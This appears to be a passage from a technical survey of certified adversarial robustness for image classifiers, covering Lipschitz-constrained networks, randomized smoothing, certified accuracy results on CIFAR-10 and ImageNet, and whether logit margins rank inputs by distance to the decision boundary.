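GloRo training keeps the product of spectral norms small, but the product can still overstate the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. Any product of them does too, so its true constant is 1, which equals the product of their spectral norms.

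Brau and colleagues sort the ways of building such layers by where the constraint acts. A penalty in the loss can push each weight matrix $W$ towards $W^\top W=I$, the defining property of an orthogonal matrix, but the result is only approximately orthogonal. Most methods instead compute the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose output always meets the constraint. One such formula takes the matrix exponential of a matrix $A$ with $A^\top=-A$:

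$$\exp\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\a&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos a&-\sin a\\\sin a&\cos a\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer is a rotation for any value of $a$. The optimizer can also keep a weight matrix orthogonal by moving along the surface of orthogonal matrices at each update.

The nonlinear function between layers causes a subtler loss. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but when a ReLU network computes $|x|$, the bound from its weight norms always overstates the slope. The network needs two units, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,1)$ each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 2, although the slope never exceeds 1. Sorting a pair of values instead of setting negative ones to zero avoids this. If the layer computes $(x/\sqrt2,-x/\sqrt2)$, sorts the pair with the larger value first and multiplies it by $(1/\sqrt2,-1/\sqrt2)$, the result is $|x|$ and both sets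 of weights have norm 1. Leino and colleagues found that GloRo networks did substantially better with this sorting function, called MinMax, than with ReLU.

Standard building blocks are also hard to use in such networks. The slope of an attention layer, the core of a transformer, grows without limit as its input grows, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Convolutions can be 1-Lipschitz, but requiring them to preserve distances exactly is restrictive. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is $-1$, flips its sign. Their networks therefore contain no convolutions and instead shift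 a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

A GloRo network on CIFAR-10 had 77.0% clean accuracy, against 85.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. Part of this loss is deliberate. In Lipschitz-margin training, a very large $c$ makes a constant function the best solution, and smaller values give a compromise between that function and the ordinary one. Hu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter design on ImageNet for two $L_2$ radii. Its clean accuracy was 57.0% for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 41.0% for a radius of 1.

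But the limit on the slope doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. According to the theorem by Leino and colleagues, a function of slope 1 can separate any training set whose classes are far enough apart. Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU units can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The networks people trained, however, were too small or too hard to optimize, and Hu and colleagues note that they often failed to fit even the CIFAR-100 training images. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%.

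At a radius of 108/255, however, the larger network had a lower certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a certificate of at least the stated radius. It fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to robust overfitting. Also training the 256-million-parameter network on synthetic images raised its certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9% and its clean accuracy to 88.2%. Much of the loss of accuracy that seems to come from a small Lipschitz constant is therefore due to a shortage of data and scale.

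### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. It takes any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier's answer at $x$ as the class that the base classifier gives most often to copies of $x$ with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within the $L_2$ radius

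$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$, and likewise $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$.

The proof finds the base classifier that would lose its votes fastest as the input moves. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the right side, the boundary must be $1.28\,\sigma=0.64$ away from the input. Moving the input 0.3 towards it lowers the share to 75%, and moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%, a tie. Any other base classifier with the same 90% keeps at least as large a share after the same move. No larger radius can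 be guaranteed, because the linear classifier fails just beyond 0.64.

Smoothing is another way to fix a Lipschitz constant. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a smoothed probability, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the base classifier. With these transformed probabilities as logits, the margin in the example is 2.56. The gap between two such logits can change by at most $2/\sigma=4$ per unit of distance, so the guaranteed distance is again $2.56/4=0.64$. The scale of the base network's own logits doesn't affect this distance, because multiplying them by ten changes none of its votes.

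The base classifier must classify very noisy images. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of 27.7, about 43 times the certified radius. Ordinary networks fail on such images, so researchers train the base classifier on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 using Laplace and uniform noise and an $L_1$ radius of 0.5. Earlier methods certified 10% to 13% of images without noise in training, about what guessing would achieve, and 56% to 70% with it. More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had 67% clean accuracy at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

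### Confidence levels and other norms

$p_A$ cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so the method counts votes over a sample of noisy copies and replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence limit. This is usually the Clopper–Pearson limit, which exceeds the true probability with probability at most $\alpha$, commonly set to 0.001. Setting $p_B$ to one minus this limit gives $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The table shows the radius for $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$.

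| Noisy copies | Votes for the top class | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies certifies no more than about $3.8\,\sigma$, which *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) rounds to $4\sigma$. The sampling is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Hu and colleagues say that most evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images, and they consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate too high for security-critical uses.

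The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and does not cover the base network run once on the clean photograph. As with any certificate, the prediction does not change within the radius, but it may still be wrong.

Gaussian noise suits the $L_2$ norm. An $L_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ can have an $L_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, so the $L_\infty$ certificate is the $L_2$ one divided by $\sqrt d$ (*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, 2023). The radius of 0.64 becomes 2.9 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 steps on a 224 × 224 photograph. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent noise in each pixel, the largest certifiable $L_p$ radius with $p>2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$.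 Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so no other distribution in the class can improve on it. Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that high-resolution images stay recognizable under stronger noise, so $\sigma$ can grow with the resolution.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 that Hu and colleagues report for 1-Lipschitz networks at three $L_2$ radii. An $L_2$ change of 36/255 is small, enough to alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

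| Network | Year | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 2022 | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 2025 | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 2026 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 2025 | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512M parameters | 2026 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

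In 2021, Leino and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 58.4% for GloRo and 64.2% for randomized smoothing at a radius of 36/255. The best 1-Lipschitz networks now certify far more images at this radius than smoothing did then. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because smoothing has also improved, partly by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying.

Smoothing still does better at large radii and on larger images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified about 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, with 57% clean accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network. However, LipNeXt needs only one pass per certificate, while smoothing needs thousands, and its guarantee doesn't depend on a random sample.

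Attacks give higher estimates of robustness than certificates. For the GloRo network on CIFAR-10, 69.2% of test images withstood a PGD attack at 36/255 and 58.4% had a certificate, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. On handwritten digits the gap was 2 percentage points at a radius of 0.3 and 19 at 1.58. The gap is larger for networks trained only to resist attacks. Pintor and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.91 for a CIFAR-10 network trained on $L_2$ attacks. If the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy keeps falling at the rate in the table, the median certified distance over its correctly classified images is about 0.53. The networks differ, but it is encouraging that the two medians are within a factor of two.

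The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is much larger in $L_\infty$ than in $L_2$. On CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ certificate of 108/255 covers only about 2 brightness steps in $L_\infty$. The best LipNeXt guarantees 55.8% accuracy at that radius, while Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 73.7% under attack at 8 steps. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for $L_2$, so methods designed for $L_\infty$ could certify more than this conversion suggests.

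### How tight the bound has to be

Leino and colleagues tested how close the computed Lipschitz bound was to the true constant on CIFAR-10. The bound for their ordinary network was above ten million, so a logit margin of 10 guaranteed a distance of less than a millionth. The bound for the GloRo network was 15.8, so the same margin guaranteed several tenths. A search for steep places in the GloRo network found a slope of at least 11.0, which means the bound was at most 1.4 times too large. Around typical images the largest slope found was lower, 3.7 on average, and a single global constant doesn't certify the extra distance that this lower slope would allow.

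The limiting case is a classifier whose slope is exactly 1 around the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed for this, called signed distance classifiers. In a two-class problem, the size of their score near the boundary equals the distance to it, as in a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1. For other networks, the logit margin gives a more useful guarantee the closer the bound is to the real slope. With a loose bound, the margin is at best a statistical clue to the distance.

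A bound that is too small is worse than a loose one because it produces false certificates. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates $L$ and enlarges every certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the original GloRo certifier while building a formally verified replacement. In one demonstration, the original certifier certified 98.42% of the handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that distance.

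## When the logit margin ranks inputs by distance

Without a tight Lipschitz bound on the network, the logit margin guarantees almost no distance to the decision boundary, but it may still rank inputs correctly by that distance. A correct ranking and a suitable cut-off are enough to find the decisions that an attacker could overturn. Ngnawé and colleagues found that ranking by logit margin nearly matches ranking by distance in most of the adversarially trained image classifiers they tested.

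### Margin consistency and the threshold theorem

They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$d_p(x_1)\le d_p(x_2)\iff m(x_1)\le m(x_2)$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the two largest logits, and $d_p$ is the distance to the nearest change of decision, whether or not the decision is correct. A network can be margin-consistent without the two being proportional, for example if $m$ always equals the square of $d_p$. The one-unit network from earlier sections is not margin-consistent, because the input 10 has twice the logit margin of the input 5 but is a fifth as far from the decision boundary.

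An input is fragile at radius $\epsilon$ if its distance to the decision boundary is at most $\epsilon$, and robust otherwise. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, at every radius, some threshold on the logit margin separates the fragile inputs from the robust ones without error.

Consistency is enough because, for any finite set of inputs, the logit margin of the fragile input furthest from the boundary can serve as the threshold $\lambda$. In a consistent network, every input that is no further away has a margin of at most $\lambda$, and every input that is further away has a larger one. The inputs with margins up to $\lambda$ are therefore exactly the fragile ones.

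If the margin ranks two inputs in the wrong order, then at some radius no margin threshold flags only the fragile one. For example, one input might be 9 brightness steps from the boundary with a margin of 2, and another 5 steps away with a margin of 3. At a radius of 8 steps only the second is fragile, but any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the first. The exception is two inputs at exactly the same distance with different margins, which violate the definition but don't make any threshold fail. Such ties hardly matter in practice.

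### Correlations in 32 robust networks

No trained network orders every pair correctly, so Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the logit margins agreed with the $L_\infty$ distances that FAB found. They tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, most of them from RobustBench. Except for two CIFAR-10 networks, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.85, so the logit margin ordered between 84% and about 92% of image pairs correctly.

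The table shows how well the logit margin identified images that are fragile at 8/255. The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing gives 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of robust images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

| Data | Network | Kendall correlation | Detection score | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
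|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MMA | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DyART | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed radius, ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, ResNet-18 | 0.74 | 94.6% | 30.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Most robust network tested | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest correlation | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
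| CIFAR-100 | Lowest correlation | 0.74 | 94.4% | 30.4% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest correlation (tied) | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% | 28.9% |

These scores are high, but they still allow many errors. The most robust network has at least 6,700 robust images in the test set, so a false alarm rate of 17.9% means wrongly flagging about 1,200 of them, while still missing one fragile image in twenty.

A network's robust accuracy is largely unrelated to the correlation between its logit margins and distances to the decision boundary. A CIFAR-100 network with 19.0% robust accuracy had a correlation of 0.83, higher than that of the most robust CIFAR-10 network. The result also holds for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for $L_2$ robustness, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.80, and for five ImageNet networks, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.78 on 1,000 images each.

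If FAB overestimated the distances of images with large logit margins, the rankings by margin and by distance would look more alike than they are. FAB's match with AutoAttack doesn't rule this out, because the two were compared at only one radius.

Each network also needs its own threshold, which has to be set by attacking a sample of images. The threshold that detected 95% of the fragile images was a logit margin of 1.2 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 in another. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images and chose the threshold that best reproduced the robust accuracy on them. They then estimated robust accuracy on all 10,000 images by counting those that were correctly classified with a margin above the threshold. For most CIFAR-10 networks, attacking as few as 300 images gave estimates with an average error below two percentage points.

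### The two exceptions

MMA (Ding and colleagues) and DyART both train on each image's own distance to the boundary, and both have low correlations between logit margin and distance. The thresholds that caught 95% of the fragile images in these networks also flagged more than four fifths of the robust ones, which makes the logit margin nearly useless for detecting fragile images.

Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART. The order of the inputs must therefore change mainly in the earlier layers, between the pixels and the features.

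The training loss may be one reason. Both methods train on boundary points, where the logit margin is close to zero, and on clean images, where cross-entropy raises the margin whatever the distance. Neither part ties an image's margin to its distance from the boundary. Measurement error may also contribute. Stronger attacks had already lowered the MMA network's robust accuracy by almost six points, so FAB could have missed nearby boundary points too. But training on distances doesn't always spoil the order. An $L_2$ network that appears, from its label, to be another MMA model had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest of the ten $L_2$ networks, though not by much.

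### Why the two orders can agree

The logit margin depends on the distance and on how steeply the score gap falls on the way to the boundary. If the second-highest class is also the nearest one, then

$$m(x)=s(x)\,d_p(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the average rate at which the gap falls along the shortest path to the boundary. Suppose one image is 4 steps from the boundary and another is 8 steps away. If the gap falls by 0.5 per step for the first and 0.2 for the second, their margins are 2 and 1.6, and the order is wrong. This happens only if the slopes differ by a larger factor than the distances. A network is therefore margin-consistent if its slope is similar for all images, even if that slope is large.

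Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks come close to this because their features preserve distances near the boundary. Let $h(x)$ be the features of an image, $x'$ its nearest boundary point, and $\kappa$ a constant such that $\|x-x'\|=\kappa\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|$. If $h(x')$ is also the nearest boundary point in feature space, and the weight differences in the last layer all have norm $C$, then

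$$m(x)=C\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|=\frac{C}{\kappa}\,\|x-x'\|$$

The slope is then $C/\kappa$ for every image. The evidence is that the measured feature distance between each image and its closest adversarial example correlated with both the input distance and the logit margin.

This supports Ngnawé and colleagues' account but doesn't establish it, since the correlations would also appear if the features preserved only the order of the distances. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so the features cannot preserve distances in all directions. The account requires them to do so only in directions at right angles to the boundary. Other researchers measured flatter boundaries and more nearly linear behaviour after adversarial training, which also fits the account.

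### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

If the score gap has Lipschitz constant $L$, an input at distance $d$ from the decision boundary has a logit margin of at most $Ld$. With $L=4$, inputs at distances 1 and 2 can have margins of up to 4 and 8. Margins of 3 and 2 are therefore possible, and they would rank the closer input as farther away.

If the margin's slope is at most $L$, every input within $\epsilon$ of the boundary has a margin of at most $L\epsilon$, so a threshold of $L\epsilon$ flags all of them. It may also flag many robust inputs, because the margin can stay small far from the boundary if the network is flat there. A lower limit on the slope would reduce this problem. If $ad\le m\le Ld$ for every input, where $m$ is the margin, $d$ is the distance to the boundary and $a>0$, the margin can rank two inputs in the wrong order only if their distances differ by a factor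 of at most $L/a$.

The slope also matters when comparing different networks. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compared adversarially trained networks by logit margin alone and found that methods which give some images more weight in training left more margins close to zero than plain adversarial training did. That comparison is fair only if the networks have similar slopes. Slopes seem to vary a lot between robust networks, since the same threshold of 8/255 corresponds to margins from 1.2 to 11.0.

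### Learning a score from the features

A network whose logit margin ranks inputs by distance in the wrong order may still have features that contain the right order. To test this, Ngnawé and colleagues measured the input distances of 5,000 training images, held out 1,000 of the images for validation, and trained a small separate network to predict the distances from the features of the MMA and DyART networks. The small network had five layers of 512 units and minimized the squared error between its output, which they call a pseudo-margin, and the measured distance.

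| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | Detection score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| DyART | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The features therefore contain much more information about distance than the logit margin does. But both correlations are below the lowest correlation among the other networks, and a false alarm rate of 51.1% is too high for most uses. Any errors in the attack that supplied the training distances also carry over to the pseudo-margin.

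### Ordinarily trained networks

At a radius of 8/255, almost every image is fragile for an ordinary network, so a threshold on the logit margin has almost no robust images to separate from fragile ones. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore study only robust networks. Ranking by logit margin could still match ranking by distance at much smaller radii, since the theorem applies at any radius, but they don't test this.

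Older evidence suggests that logit margin and distance rank inputs differently in ordinary networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, trained two 12-layer networks on handwritten digits and searched for the nearest boundary point to each image. The misclassified digits tended to be much closer to the boundary than the correctly classified ones, yet many had very high softmax scores. High confidence implies a large logit margin, so a ranking by margin would have placed these digits among those far from the boundary. They measured distance in 100 wavelet coefficients, which summarize each digit's pattern at several scales, rather than in pixels.

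The logit margin can be a better guide to which images change class under random changes than under adversarial ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studied 84 trained convolutional and transformer networks and found that the images whose class changed under perturbations such as Gaussian noise mostly had small logit margins. In the convolutional networks, how far the logits moved was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so images with small margins changed class more often because a smaller movement was enough. An attacker follows the steepest direction, where the slope can vary much more between images.

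Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a point with any logit margin can have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant. This rules out a general guarantee from the margin, but it doesn't show that the boundary is close. For example, the score gap $10+0.1\sin(cx)$ becomes arbitrarily steep as $c$ grows but never falls below 9.9.

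Asante and colleagues aim to save computation by attacking only some of the training images. Other researchers had proposed in 2025 to choose these images by logit margin. Asante and colleagues instead choose the images with the highest ratio of logit change to pixel change under a transformation such as a flip or a crop. They report robust accuracy similar to or better than that of competing methods while attacking only 20% to 30% of each batch. These transformations usually move an image much further than an attack of 8/255 does, so the ratio is at best indirect evidence about the nearby boundary.

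### Adversarial and shifted inputs

The correlations describe unaltered test images, but a deployed network may receive inputs that someone has already changed. Suppose an attacker moves an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to an adversarial example $x'$. The gap between the old and new classes has to fall by at least the sum of the two logit margins, so

$$m(x)+m(x')\le L\epsilon$$

With $L=10$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, an image with a margin of 3 can become an adversarial example with a margin of at most 2. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this limit to treat a small margin as a sign of an attack. The limit is useful only if $L$ is small. In the panda example, GoogLeNet's logit margin was larger on the altered photograph than on the original.

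Ngnawé and colleagues found that the adversarial examples FAB produced in their distance measurements had very small margins. In the ResNet-18 with fixed-radius training, 99% had a margin of at most 0.06, far below the detection threshold of 11.0. This is a weak test of detection, because FAB looks for points just across the boundary. An attacker who knows about the threshold could push further into the wrong class, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

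They also leave open whether the ranking holds when inputs come from a different distribution. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied margin consistency to microscope slides of lung tumours. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these compare features with logits, so they are not evidence about input distances. The network that did best on slides from an outside dataset was 80.1% accurate there, a drop of 14.7 percentage points.

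Longer training could also make the logit margin worse at ranking inputs by distance. When training continues well past zero training error, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly around the class average, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, whatever their distance to the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks don't collapse fully, and that the remaining differences between images carry the information about distance.
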